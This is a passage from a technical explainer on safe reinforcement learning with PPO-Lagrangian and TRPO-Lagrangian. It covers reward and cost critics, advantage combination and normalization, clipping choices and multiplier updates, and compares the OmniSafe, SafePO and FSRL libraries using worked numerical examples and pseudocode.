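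Few implementations set both the discount factor and λ_GAE separately for reward and cost, though the two formulas allow it. SafePO, another library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, lists a discount factor of 0.99 and a λ_GAE of 0.95 for both reward and cost. FSRL, a third library, has one discount factor and one λ_GAE for all its critics. OmniSafe has a setting for a separate cost discount factor, but its code for on-policy advantages applies one discount factor to both signals and separates only the λ_GAE values. By contrast, the PPO-Lagrangian settings in *RECREG* (2026) include cost discounts of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 and reward discounts of 0.95 and 0.99.

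### A three-step example

Suppose a robot takes three steps to a goal and knocks over a vase on the second. Both discount factors are 0.8 and both λ_GAE values are 0.5, so each later error counts 0.4 times as much as the one before it. The critics' estimates are imperfect, as they would be during training, and the value after the last step is zero.

| Step | r | c | V_r | V_c | δ_r | δ_c | A_r | A_c |
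|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 |

The advantages are easiest to compute backwards. At step 2 the cost critic predicted a further cost of 0.25 and none occurred, so A_c is −0.25. At step 1 it is 0.7 + 0.4 × (−0.25) = 0.6, and at step 0 it is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.44. The first action incurred no cost itself, but its cost advantage is positive because it took the robot to a state with a higher expected cost, where the robot then hit the vase.

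With λ = 0.5, the combined advantages A_r − λA_c are 0.14, 0.10 and 0.625, so the policy update would make all three actions more likely. With λ = 1 and the same table entries, they are −0.08, −0.20 and 0.75, so the update would make the two actions that led to the collision less likely.

### When one critic gives the same answer

RCPO would train a single critic V̂ on the penalized reward r − λc. If its values are exact, they equal V_r − λV_c, because the expectation of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expectations. This requires the same policy, the same λ and the same discount factor γ throughout. The penalized critic's one-step error is then:

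δ̂(t) = (r_t − λc_t) + γV̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t) = δ_r(t) − λδ_c(t)

Generalized advantage estimation multiplies these errors by fixed weights and adds them up. If reward and cost also share the same λ_GAE, the weights are the same for both, which gives:

Â(t) = A_r(t) − λA_c(t)

The advantages match even when the value estimates are inexact, as long as V̂ equals V_r − λV_c at the visited states. In the example, the reward and cost critics are both inaccurate. With λ = 0.5, a penalized critic with values of 2.3, 1.75 and 1.375 has temporal-difference errors of 0.1, −0.15 and 0.625, which give the same advantages as before, 0.14, 0.10 and 0.625.

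The cost limit d has dropped out of the derivation because no action can change the Lagrangian's λd term. *SoNIC* (2024), a method for robots that move among pedestrians, spreads this term over an episode of T steps as λd/T and notes that its advantage is always zero. That holds for episodes of fixed length. If an action can end the episode early, a constant bonus at every step would reward longer episodes, so it is safer to leave the term out of the reward.

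### What breaks the equality

When λ changes, the equality fails until the penalized critic has adapted to the new λ. Separate critics have to adapt only to changes in the policy, which itself responds to the new λ.

Approximation error is a second source of difference. A critic that is linear in fixed features and fit by least squares to the same data would still satisfy the equality, because the fit is linear in its targets. Neural networks trained by gradient descent lack this linearity. With two networks, the error in the combined value is the reward critic's error minus λ times the cost critic's. In *RECREG*, λ starts at 10 or 100, so a cost error of 0.1 matters as much as a reward error of 1 or 10. A single critic would also have this problem, since the scale of its targets grows with λ.

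The discount factor determines what a critic estimates. A collision 20 steps ahead counts for 0.82 at a discount of 0.99, for 0.36 at 0.95 and for 0.12 at 0.9. If reward uses 0.99 and cost uses 0.9, a critic with one discount factor generally cannot reproduce A_r − λA_c, however accurate it is. A lower cost discount makes the cost estimate less noisy and attributes the cost of an accident mostly to the last few actions before it. This suits hazards that the agent can avoid at short notice. A cost discount of 0.9 would be a poor choice for a fast vehicle that needs 30 steps to stop, because only about 4% of the collision's cost would be attributed to the decision to speed up.

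Using different values of λ_GAE for reward and cost is less serious. With exact critics, every TD error after the current step is zero on average, so the expected advantage is the same for any λ_GAE and only the variance changes. With inexact critics, λ_GAE also affects the bias.

### Discounted value against episodic cost

In the experiments that made these algorithms standard, updating the multiplier by comparing the cost critic's estimate for the starting state with d would have failed badly. Ray and colleagues limited the undiscounted cost of 1,000-step episodes to 25. An agent that reaches this limit at a steady 0.025 per step has a discounted cost of only about 2.5 at γ = 0.99. The agent would therefore appear far below the limit, and the algorithm would reduce λ towards zero. The critic's estimate would reach 25 only at a cost rate of 0.25 per step, or 250 unsafe steps per episode.

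Dividing d by ten would repair the comparison only for agents whose costs arrive at a steady rate. The discounted sum depends on when the costs occur:

| Timing of 25 unsafe steps | Episodic cost | Discounted cost from the start |
|---|---|---|
| The first 25 steps | 25 | 22.2 |
| Equally likely at any step | 25 | 2.5 |
| The last 25 steps | 25 | 0.001 |

PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian therefore take the level of cost from complete episodes and use the cost critic only for the direction of the policy update, through A_c. OmniSafe's code for PPO-Lagrangian reads the mean episodic cost from the training log, updates λ, and then updates the policy and both critics. *SoNIC* likewise updates λ from the mean cost of the past few episodes.

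Another benefit of this arrangement is that a critic that underestimates cost cannot by itself make the algorithm treat the limit as satisfied. As in RCPO, though, the policy update reduces discounted cost, so a second critic does not remove the problem of costs that come very late.

Some versions use discounted cost for both purposes. The PPO-Lagrangian pseudocode in *CS885 Lecture 10* (Poupart, 2025) updates λ with the discounted cost return. This is consistent if the limit also refers to discounted cost, but using the usual limit of 25 would permit about ten times the intended cost rate.

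*Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) describes an off-policy Lagrangian method, based on soft actor-critic (SAC), that compares the cost critic directly with a threshold of 0.05, using a cost discount of 0.9. If cost accrued at a steady rate, this threshold would correspond to 0.005 per step, or 5 per 1,000 steps. The actual relation is looser because the critic's target assumes that the agent will choose the lowest-cost action at every later step. There is more reason to use such a threshold in off-policy methods, since their stored data come from many old policies and do not directly show the current policy's episodic cost. But the threshold has to be tuned, which loses much of the appeal of d, a limit that a person could state in advance.

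### Building and training the cost critic

The simplest design gives the policy and each critic its own network. Ray and colleagues used separate policy and value networks, each with two hidden layers of 256 units. They combined all safety requirements into a single cost, so they needed only one cost critic. A task with several cost limits needs more cost critics. *PPO-EAL* (2026), a variant of PPO for robot control, uses a separate cost value network and multiplier for each cost function.

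Networks can also share layers. In *SoNIC*, the actor and the reward critic share part of their structure, but the cost critic has independent parameters. A network could share more by using one body with two output heads, one for reward and one for cost, which would let the cost head use features learned from the more frequent reward signal. The drawback is that both losses would update the same parameters. If the typical reward error is 10 and the typical cost error is 0.5, the squared-error gradient reaching the shared layers is 20 times as large from the reward head as from the cost head, other things being equal.

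Weights on the two losses can correct such an imbalance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024), which trains PPO-Lagrangian agents on limits written in ordinary language, adds the value losses to the policy loss with coefficients on the value terms. FSRL sums all critic losses with equal weight, multiplies the sum by 0.25, and adds it to the policy loss. A single optimizer then updates everything. If the user turns on gradient clipping, FSRL limits the combined gradient of all networks, so a large error in the cost critic also shrinks the policy's step, even when the networks are separate.

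The cost signal is usually coarse. In Ray and colleagues' tasks, the cost of a step is 1 if anything unsafe happens and 0 otherwise, so hitting two objects at once counts the same as hitting one. They used batches of 30,000 steps for the simpler robots. At the limit of 0.025 per step, a batch of that size contains about 750 unsafe steps, while a batch of 2,048 steps, as in *RECREG*, would contain about 51. Unsafe steps tend to come in runs, for example while a robot crosses a danger zone, so there are fewer separate incidents than unsafe steps.

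The regression is easier than it would seem from these numbers, because the targets are discounted sums of future costs and are much less sparse than the costs themselves. At γ = 0.99, a single collision raises the target by 0.99 one step earlier and by 0.37 a hundred steps earlier. Very rare events are still hard to predict. If one visit in a hundred to some state leads to an immediate collision and the other visits lead to no cost, the best prediction there is 0.01. A critic that always predicts 0 has almost the same squared error, so training on this loss does little to correct it.

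One remedy is to add a smoother signal to the cost. Joshua Achiam and colleagues shaped the cost with a learned predictor of failures in their 2017 experiments with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a version of TRPO that calculates its penalty from scratch at every update. Ray and colleagues left this shaping out of their CPO runs.

OmniSafe also has a fixed penalty coefficient w, 0 by default, that affects what the reward critic learns. OmniSafe subtracts w·c from the reward before calculating the reward advantage, so when w is above 0, the reward critic becomes a penalized critic like RCPO's, but with a constant weight. Running PPO-Lagrangian with this setting would count cost twice. With equal λ_GAE values and matching critics, the combined advantage would be A_r − (w + λ)A_c, and the logged multiplier λ would be lower than the true weight on cost.

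### Centering, rescaling and the meaning of λ

PPO implementations commonly standardize the advantages in a batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. With a single critic for the penalized reward, this preserves the tradeoff set by λ, because the division scales reward and cost by the same factor. With separate reward and cost advantages, the programmer has to decide whether and how to standardize each one.

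Subtracting the mean from the advantages matters less than dividing by their standard deviation, which changes how much cost counts relative to reward. Subtracting the mean shifts every advantage by the same constant. This does not change the expected policy gradient, since the policy cannot make all actions more likely at once. The shift can still change which actions PPO's clipping affects, because clipping depends on the sign of the advantage.

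OmniSafe and FSRL normalize advantages differently. When the user switches the options on, OmniSafe standardizes the reward advantages over the whole batch but only centers the cost advantages. The comments in its code describe the same treatment for both, but the code never divides the cost advantages by their standard deviation. FSRL standardizes the reward and cost advantages separately, in every minibatch and by default.

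Let σ_r and σ_c be the standard deviations of the two advantages. Multiplying the combined advantage by σ_r does not alter the balance between reward and cost, and it shows how much a unit of the original cost advantage weighs against a unit of the original reward advantage:

| Treatment | Combined advantage, without the means | Effective weight on cost | At λ = 0.5, σ_r = 2, σ_c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
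| No rescaling | A_r − λA_c | λ | 0.5 |
| Only reward rescaled (OmniSafe) | A_r/σ_r − λA_c | λσ_r | 1 |
| Both rescaled (FSRL) | A_r/σ_r − λA_c/σ_c | λσ_r/σ_c | 10 |

The same λ of 0.5 can therefore produce a penalty 20 times as strong in one program as in another. The effective weight can also change during training while λ stays fixed. If the agent becomes safer and σ_c falls from 0.1 to 0.02, the effective weight rises from 10 to 50 under FSRL's rule but stays at 1 under OmniSafe's. The effective weight changes with σ_r under both rules.

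An advantage of rescaling is that it removes the units of the cost. If a designer recorded each collision as 10 instead of 1, OmniSafe's cost advantages would be ten times as large, while FSRL's standardized ones would stay the same once the critic had learned the new scale. The multiplier update would still depend on the units in both libraries because it uses the episodic cost.

Rescaling looks less attractive when costs are rare. If one step in a minibatch of 64, the size SafePO lists for PPO, has a cost advantage of 1 and all others have 0, standardization turns the 1 into about 7.9. If four steps have a cost advantage of 1, each becomes about 3.8. The penalty for the same mistake therefore depends on how many similar mistakes are in the minibatch. When the cost advantages contain only small critic errors, standardization also enlarges this noise to the same spread as the reward signal,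 while centering alone would leave it small. These arguments rest on arithmetic rather than experiments, and the adaptive multiplier can offset part of the difference by settling at another value.

Ray and colleagues give the network sizes, batch sizes and cost limit for their baselines, but their description of the method omits how they scaled the advantages. Anyone reproducing that detail has to check the code, which OpenAI released as Safety Starter Agents, according to its *Safety Gym* announcement. Copying only a starting value or learning rate for λ from one implementation to another is risky, because the same number can weight cost differently in each.

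## Combining the advantages and updating the policy

Before they change the policy, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian merge the reward advantage and the cost advantage of each action into one number, the combined advantage:

A = (A_r − λA_c) / (1 + λ)

The numerator is the penalized advantage that RCPO's single critic would also give under the conditions described above. The denominator is the (1+λ) normalization. OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian code uses this formula, and OmniSafe's *The Lagrange Algorithms* gives the same one for TRPO-Lagrangian. SafePO computes the numerator first, then divides it by λ + 1. A policy loss formula in OmniSafe's documentation omits the division, but the code performs it.

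### A weighted average of reward and cost

With u = λ/(1+λ), the combined advantage becomes:

A = (1 − u)A_r − uA_c

The combined advantage is (A_r − λA_c)/(1+λ), so the weights on reward and cost, 1/(1+λ) and λ/(1+λ), add up to one. At λ = 0 it equals the ordinary reward advantage, A_r. At λ = 1 reward and cost count equally, and as λ grows it approaches −A_c.

Consider an action that is better than average for the task but also costlier than average, with A_r = 2 and A_c = 1.5:

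| λ | Weight on reward | Weight on cost | A_r − λA_c | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −2.5 | −0.625 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −11.5 | −1.15 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | −146.5 | −1.465 |

The sign changes at λ = 4/3, so the update makes the action more likely below that value and less likely above it. The division changes the size of the number but not its sign.

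Increasing the multiplier λ shifts less weight to cost when λ is already large. Raising λ from 0 to 1 moves half of the total weight to cost, while raising it from 9 to 99 moves only 9 percentage points. Stooke and colleagues suggest that an algorithm could adjust the cost weight u directly, between 0 and 1, but leave the experiment to future work.

### Why implementations divide by 1 + λ

Without division by 1 + λ, the policy follows the gradient g_r − λg_c, where g_r and g_c are the gradients of the reward and cost objectives. At high λ the second term dominates, and the gradient grows roughly in proportion to λ. Stooke and colleagues warn that the parameters can then change so much in one update that learning becomes unstable, so they use the division to keep the step size consistent. For a fixed λ this leaves the best policy unchanged, because dividing an objective by a positive constant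 does not move its maximum.

The divided gradient, (1 − u)g_r − ug_c, is no longer than the larger of g_r and g_c. If both have length 1 and λ is 50, the undivided gradient has a length between 49 and 51, while the divided one has a length of at most 1. For an optimizer that takes plain gradient steps, the division has the same effect as dividing the policy's learning rate by 1 + λ.

Dividing the penalized advantage, A_r − λA_c, by 1 + λ weakens the reward signal. An action with A_r = 2 and A_c = 0 has a penalized advantage of 2 at every λ, but its combined advantage at λ = 9 is 0.2. With plain gradient steps, the agent would then learn even harmless improvements at a tenth of the usual speed.

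However, TRPO and most versions of PPO do not take plain gradient steps and already control step size in other ways, so the division may be partly or wholly redundant. The next two arguments are derived from the update formulas, not from experiments.

### How much the division changes in each optimizer

Suppose a positive constant k multiplies the gradient g of the surrogate objective. In TRPO's step formula, the factor F⁻¹g becomes k times as long, and the square root becomes k times as small:

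√(2δ / k²gᵀF⁻¹g) · kF⁻¹g = √(2δ / gᵀF⁻¹g) · F⁻¹g

The step is the same for any constant k. Since λ is fixed during a policy update, 1/(1+λ) is one such constant, so TRPO-Lagrangian takes the same ideal step with or without the division. The conjugate gradient method preserves this property, apart from small numerical tolerances. In this algorithm, λ affects only the direction of the step, turning it towards lower cost or higher reward, while the KL bound δ sets the step's length.

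PPO usually uses Adam, an optimizer that keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. Each step is the learning rate times the first average divided by the square root of the second. If every gradient doubles, both the numerator and the denominator double, so a constant factor cancels almost exactly. PPO's clipping is also unaffected, because a positive factor multiplies the clipped and unclipped terms equally.

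A factor that changes during training does not cancel, because with the usual settings Adam averages the gradient over roughly the last 10 steps and its square over roughly the last 1,000. If a parameter's gradient has long been 1 and jumps to 10 because λ has risen, Adam's step grows to 5.2 times its normal size after 17 updates. It is still 3.1 times normal after 100 updates and 1.3 times after 1,000.

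The effect lasts longer when the gradient falls. If it drops from 10 back to 1, the step shrinks to about a tenth of its normal size within 100 updates and is still only 16% of normal after 1,000. Without the division, an agent could keep learning slowly long after it had become safe and λ had fallen. Real gradients are noisy and change sign, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism but don't measure its typical strength.

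How much dividing by 1 + λ helps depends on how quickly λ changes relative to the number of gradient steps. SafePO's settings change λ by roughly 0.035 per batch, which changes 1 + λ by at most about 3.5%. A batch of 20,000 steps in minibatches of 64 gives 313 gradient steps per pass, so Adam has enough steps to adapt. Stooke and colleagues took only eight gradient steps per batch, so an average over 1,000 steps would span 125 batches, and their multiplier could change quickly. The division should help much more in that setting.

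Their policy shared parameters with the reward and cost critics, which is another reason for the division. Without it, a high λ would enlarge only the policy's part of the shared gradient, which would then outweigh the critics' parts. Adam cannot restore the balance, because it rescales only the sum of the gradients. With FSRL's optional limit on the combined gradient, a large policy gradient would shrink the critics' steps even in separate networks.

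OpenAI's *Source code for spinup.algos.pytorch.ppo.ppo*, an implementation of ordinary PPO from the teaching library Spinning Up, standardizes the advantages. Applying the same step to the combined advantage would cancel the division, along with any other constant factor, before the policy update. OmniSafe and FSRL rescale the advantages before combining them, so the factor remains.

Stooke and colleagues divided by (1+λ) for all their agents, including the traditional Lagrangian baselines, so their experiments do not isolate the effect of this normalization. The case for it rests on the formulas. On that basis, it is redundant in TRPO-Lagrangian, a useful precaution in PPO-Lagrangian with separate networks, and probably more important when the policy and critics share layers or λ changes fast.

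### One training iteration in full

The following pseudocode describes PPO-Lagrangian with a clipped combined advantage. K is the maximum number of passes over the batch.

```
Start with: policy π_θ, critics V_r and V_c, multiplier λ, cost limit d

1. Run π_θ for N steps.
   Store each state s, action a, reward r, cost c and log π_θ(a|s).
2. J_C ← mean undiscounted cost of the completed episodes
3. Update λ from J_C − d, keeping λ ≥ 0
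4. A_r, A_c ← advantages from GAE, using V_r and V_c
   R_r, R_c ← regression targets for the two critics
5. Center or rescale A_r and A_c, if the program does so
6. A ← (A_r − λ·A_c) / (1 + λ)
7. π_old ← π_θ
8. Policy update:
   repeat up to K times:
       for each minibatch:
           ρ ← π_θ(a|s) / π_old(a|s)
           L ← mean of min( ρ·A , clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A )
           take an Adam step on θ that increases L
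       if the mean KL divergence from π_old exceeds
       a threshold: stop updating the policy
9. Critic update:
   for several passes over the minibatches:
       reduce the mean of (V_r(s) − R_r)²
       reduce the mean of (V_c(s) − R_c)²
10. Discard the batch and return to step 1
```

This procedure updates the multiplier before the policy, as do OmniSafe and Stooke and colleagues, so the policy update already reflects the cost of the latest batch. Because the advantages stay fixed from step 6 onwards, a program with separate networks and optimizers can update the critics before, after or between the policy steps without changing the policy's objective. For example, OmniSafe's code for FOCOPS, a related constrained algorithm, updates both critics and then the policy on every minibatch.

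TRPO-Lagrangian changes only step 8:

```
8. Policy update:
   a. g ← gradient of the mean of ρ·A, at θ_old
   b. x ← approximate solution of F·x = g,
          by the conjugate gradient method
   c. Δ ← √(2δ / xᵀFx) · x
   d. for j = 0, 1, 2, … up to a maximum:
          θ_new ← θ_old + αʲ·Δ,   with 0 < α < 1
          if the mean of ρ·A has improved
          and the mean KL divergence is at most δ:
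              accept θ_new and stop
      if no candidate passes: keep θ_old
```

In step 8c, xᵀFx equals gᵀF⁻¹g when the conjugate gradient solution is exact. TRPO needs no clipping or repeated passes to update the policy, because it takes one large step per batch and checks that step directly. The trust region covers only the policy, so TRPO still trains the critics with ordinary gradient steps on minibatches, as shown in the pseudocode in *Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO)*, a documentation page for skrl, another reinforcement learning library.

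### The line search does not check the cost limit

The line search in step 8d accounts for cost only through the combined advantage. It does not compare the new policy's predicted cost with d or require the cost to fall.

Suppose the agent's episodic cost is 60, the limit is 25 and λ is 1. A candidate step would raise the reward part of the surrogate objective by 0.10 and the cost part by 0.05. The combined objective improves by (0.10 − 0.05)/2 = 0.025, so TRPO-Lagrangian accepts the step if the divergence is small enough, even though the agent is already far over the limit and the step is expected to raise its cost further. At λ = 3, the same step would change the objective by (0.10 − 0.15)/4 = −0.0125, and the line search would reject it.

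OmniSafe's *Constrained Policy Optimization* explains that TRPO's optimization problem limits only the distance between the old and new policies. In TRPO-Lagrangian, all the pressure to meet the cost limit therefore has to come from λ. CPO adds the cost limit to the optimization problem and derives each step from both limits.

Adding a cost check to the line search would have drawbacks. The surrogate predicts cost from the same noisy advantages as the rest of the update, so the check could reject good steps and accept bad ones. If the agent starts far above the limit, the check would also need a rule for steps that reduce the cost without yet meeting the limit. TRPO-Lagrangian avoids these drawbacks, but it can't guarantee anything about the cost of an individual update.

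### Clipping the combined advantage or its parts

The libraries' implementations of PPO-Lagrangian differ in whether they apply PPO's clipping to the combined advantage or to its parts.

OmniSafe's PPO loss accepts a single advantage, so clipping acts on the combined one, as in the pseudocode. SafePO also forms a single advantage before the PPO update. FSRL clips only the reward term and multiplies the cost advantage by the plain probability ratio:

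L = [ min( ρA_r , clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A_r ) − λρA_c ] / (1 + λ)

Stooke and colleagues clip the reward and cost terms separately. Because the policy should lower the cost, the cautious choice for the cost term is a maximum instead of PPO's minimum, so their cost term would be λ · max(ρA_c, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A_c).

At the first gradient step every ratio is 1, and the three versions give the same gradient. They separate only after the policy has moved. Take the action from the table above, with A_r = 2 and A_c = 1.5, at λ = 3 and ε = 0.2. Its combined advantage is −0.625, so all three versions begin by making it less likely. Suppose earlier gradient steps have already lowered its ratio to 0.7:

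| What the program clips | Reward term | Cost term before λ | Objective | Slope with respect to ρ | Effect on the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined advantage | – | – | −0.5 | 0 | none |
| Reward term only | 1.4 | 1.05 | −0.4375 | −0.625 | even less likely |
| Both terms separately | 1.4 | 1.2 | −0.55 | +0.5 | more likely again |

When the program clips the combined advantage, the objective is flat for ratios below 0.8, and this action no longer influences the policy. In FSRL's version, the objective keeps improving as the ratio falls to zero. When the program clips both terms separately, the cost term is flat below 0.8, but the reward term still increases with the ratio, which pushes the ratio back towards 0.8.

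The unclipped cost term can also limit how far the policy moves. At λ = 1, the same action has a combined advantage of 0.25, so the update makes it more likely. If its ratio reaches 1.3, clipping the combined advantage gives the objective a slope of zero. In FSRL's version, the reward term has stopped growing but the penalty continues to rise with the ratio, so the slope is −0.75 and the ratio moves back towards 1.2.

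FSRL leaves the cost term unclipped, which allows large corrections of unsafe behavior in a single update and could help an agent that is far over its limit. But the update then relies on the old cost advantages even after the policy has moved far from the one that collected the batch. This risk grows with λ. At λ = 9, the unclipped cost term has 90% of the weight, which removes most of PPO's protection against oversized updates.

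The versions differ more often when the policy moves further per batch. For a policy with a bell-shaped action distribution whose mean shifts by the same amount in every state, a KL divergence of 0.01 gives about 15% of the sampled actions a probability ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2. At 0.03, about 41% fall outside it. The choice of clipping therefore matters in normal training, though its effect on final reward and cost is unknown. Stooke and colleagues do not compare their version with the other two.

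Ray and colleagues do not say in their paper whether their PPO-Lagrangian clipped the cost term. Two papers can report PPO-Lagrangian results with the same λ, d and ε even though their implementations optimized different objectives.

### Early stopping in the Safety Gym version of PPO

Ray and colleagues based their PPO on Spinning Up. They write that it uses early stopping in place of other regularizers common in PPO implementations. SourcePulse's *safety-starter-agents*, a summary of the code released with the paper, adds that the agents do not normalize observations or rewards and do not clip the value loss. The aim was to compare the algorithms in a straightforward way rather than to maximize the sample efficiency of any one of them.

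OpenAI's Spinning Up documentation page *Proximal Policy Optimization* describes early stopping as a safeguard for when clipping alone lets the policy move too far. The implementation stops taking policy steps on the current batch once the mean KL divergence between the old and new policies passes a threshold. By default, it allows up to 80 policy steps per batch and sets a target divergence of 0.01.

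Early stopping is less strict than TRPO's line search. It ends the update but keeps the steps already taken, including the one that crossed the threshold. TRPO tests each candidate policy before accepting it and keeps the old policy if they all fail.

The timing of the check also differs between programs. FSRL checks only after a full pass over the minibatches and stops if the average divergence during the pass exceeds 1.5 times its target, or 0.03 at the default setting. This average can be much lower than the final divergence. If the divergence rises steadily from 0 to 0.05, the average is 0.025, so FSRL starts another pass even though the final divergence is well above the threshold. FSRL also estimates the divergence from the log-probabilities of the sampled actions, which adds noise. In its FOCOPS code, OmniSafe instead calculates the divergence between the full action distributions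 at the end of each pass.

In PPO-Lagrangian, early stopping limits how quickly the agent can respond to a rise in λ. The threshold is the same whether the agent is within its cost limit or far above it, so if a high multiplier produces large changes, the program stops sooner. This gives some protection when the cost term is unclipped. It also roughly reproduces the property derived for TRPO-Lagrangian, that λ mainly affects the direction of the update.

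### When reward and cost have different scales

The (1+λ) normalization fixes the sum of the weights, but it does not make the reward and cost terms comparable in scale. If the reward gradient has length 6 and the cost gradient has length 0.3, then at λ = 1 each gets a weight of 1/2 and they contribute 3 and 0.15 to the update, so reward has 20 times as much influence.

Stooke and colleagues illustrate the problem with two tasks that are identical except that one multiplies all rewards by a constant k. The best policy within the limit is the same in both, but the multiplier needed to enforce the limit is k times as large in the scaled task. For the delivery robot described earlier, multiplying the returns by 10 would raise λ* from 0.25 to 2.5. To reproduce the original course of training, the designer would also have to multiply λ's starting value and learning rate by 10. The balance between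 reward and cost can also shift within a single run, for example when an agent discovers how to earn large rewards, and λ then has to change as well.

Their remedy is another factor in front of the cost gradient, the ratio of the two gradient lengths:

β = ‖g_r‖ / ‖g_c‖

The policy then follows:

(1 − u)g_r − uβg_c

In the example β is 20, so at λ = 1 the reward and cost parts both have length 3. If the designer multiplies all rewards by 10, β rises to 200 and both parts have length 30. The update keeps the same direction but becomes 10 times longer. TRPO would remove that factor completely, and Adam would remove nearly all of it in a network that does not share layers with the critics.

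The rescaling also draws the final multiplier towards 1. At a constrained optimum where the limit is binding, the reward and cost gradients balance, so g_r = λ*g_c and the ratio of their lengths is λ*. β already equals this ratio, so the multiplier only has to be 1. Stooke and colleagues point out that this makes 1 an obvious starting value, although they kept 0 in their experiments. With the rescaling, the return gained per unit of extra permitted cost is λβ rather than the multiplier λ alone.

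They tested the method on Safety Gym tasks with the rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. Without the ratio, training differed greatly across the three scales. On PointGoal1, in which a simple robot moves to a series of goals while avoiding hazards, the multiplier λ for the largest rewards had not converged by the end of the run. With the ratio, the curves for cost, return and λ were nearly identical across all three scales. In runs without the ratio, multiplying the rewards and the multiplier's learning rate by the same factor left the learning dynamics unchanged, which confirmed the underlying argument.

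These tests show that the method removes sensitivity to reward scale, but not that it improves an agent whose multiplier settings already suit the task. Stooke and colleagues left β at 1 in their main experiments, and the combined-advantage formulas in OmniSafe and SafePO also omit this ratio. FSRL achieves something similar by standardizing each advantage, but this equalizes the spread of the advantages, not necessarily the lengths of the gradients.

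The ratio β amplifies noise when unsafe events are rare, as standardizing the cost advantages does, because a batch with almost no cost signal gives a small cost gradient and therefore a large β. Stooke and colleagues smooth β over successive updates, with a weight of 0.1 on each new value, which limits the effect of a single unusual batch. A long period without informative cost data could still push β up.

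Gradient length may also be a poor measure of influence, because a small change in some parameters can alter behavior more than a large change in others. Stooke and colleagues therefore tried a ratio of KL divergences, comparing how far the policy would move under an update for reward alone and under an update for cost alone. This version worked, but the learning curves matched less closely across reward scales. This may be because, for small plain gradient steps, the KL divergence grows with the square of the step size. Multiplying the rewards by 10 would then multiply the ratio by 100, when the correction needed is 10.

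Stooke and colleagues also mention the option of normalizing rewards and costs with running statistics. SafePO has switches for normalizing rewards, costs and observations. Its documentation reports that normalizing observations consistently improved results, but that normalizing rewards did not always help, particularly in the speed-limited Hopper and Walker2d tasks. Because d is in the original cost units, a program that trains the critic on normalized costs must still record the raw costs for the multiplier update.

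## Updating the multiplier from measured cost

The policy update treats λ as a fixed number. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian change it once per batch, according to the distance between the measured cost and the limit:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

J_C is the mean episodic cost of the latest batch, and η is the multiplier's learning rate. With a limit of 25 and η = 0.01, a mean cost of 40 raises λ by 0.15, and a mean cost of 15 lowers it by 0.1.

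The Lagrangian, J_R − λ(J_C − d), has derivative −(J_C − d) with respect to λ, so the update rule is gradient descent on λ. Ray and colleagues describe their baselines as combining this descent with gradient ascent on the policy's parameters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls λ a learned price of violating the constraint.

Each update to λ uses a noisy measurement of cost. A batch of 30,000 steps, as in Ray and colleagues' simpler tasks, contains only 30 episodes. If episode cost has a standard deviation of 30, the batch mean has a standard error of about 5.5, so λ keeps moving even when the policy's true cost is at the limit. These errors mostly average out when η is small, but a large η passes them on to the policy.

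With a smaller η, the agent accumulates more net violation before the penalty is large enough to hold it at its limit. As long as λ is never clipped at zero, the sum of J_C − d over all batches equals the total change in λ divided by η. If λ is clipped, the sum is at most that. Suppose a task needs λ = 1 and training starts at λ = 0. With η = 0.001, the excesses must add up to 1,000 before λ reaches 1, which takes 40 batches with a mean cost of 50 against a limit of 25. With η = 0.01, four such batches are enough. Starting λ near the level the task needs would avoid most of the violation, but the designer rarely knows that level in advance.

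OmniSafe warns of the opposite error too. If the learning rate is too large, the agent may earn little reward.

### The order of the two updates

The pseudocode for PPO-Lagrangian above updates the multiplier before the policy. The text of OmniSafe's documentation puts the multiplier update after all rounds of policy updates, but the list of function calls on the same page puts it before them.

If the algorithm updates the policy before λ, a rise in λ takes effect only after the agent has collected another batch. This delay makes oscillations harder to damp, even when λ moves slowly, as the example of a gradually changing policy below shows.

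### Projection and softplus

A negative λ would reward the agent for causing cost, so the maximum in the formula replaces any negative result with zero. OmniSafe documents this projection, and *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) also writes the standard PPO-Lagrangian update with a projection.

Another way to keep the multiplier nonnegative is to store an unrestricted number x and compute the multiplier with the softplus function, λ = ln(1 + eˣ), which is positive for every x. Ray and colleagues require λ ≥ 0, but they do not specify in their description of the method which of the two ways their code used.

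When λ = softplus(x), λ changes slowly near zero because the slope of softplus, 1 − e^(−λ), is small there. With plain gradient steps, this slope enters twice, once in the gradient for x and once when the change in x is converted to a change in λ. Compared with the projected rule at the same η, λ moves about 40% as far at λ = 1 and only 0.9% as far at λ = 0.1. An agent that starts with a tiny λ would therefore have almost no penalty for a long time.

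The Adam optimizer largely offsets one of the two factors because it rescales the gradient. Even so, with a learning rate of 0.035 and a constant violation, raising λ from 0.001 to 1 takes more than 100 updates with softplus, compared with 29 with projection. Softplus also responds more slowly after a period without violations, because x keeps falling while the agent stays under its limit and must rise back before the penalty matters again. A projected λ stops at zero, so it starts rising at the first violation.

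### Plain steps and Adam

SafePO updates λ with Adam once per epoch. Its documentation gives a starting value of 0.001, a learning rate of 0.035 and a cost limit of 25, with an episodic cost of 50 as the example. The plain rule would add 0.035 × 25 = 0.875 to the multiplier. On the first update, both of Adam's running averages contain only the current gradient, so the gradient's size cancels and the step equals the learning rate:

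| Mean episodic cost | Excess over 25 | Plain step | Adam's first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 1 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 50 | 25 | 0.875 | 0.035 |
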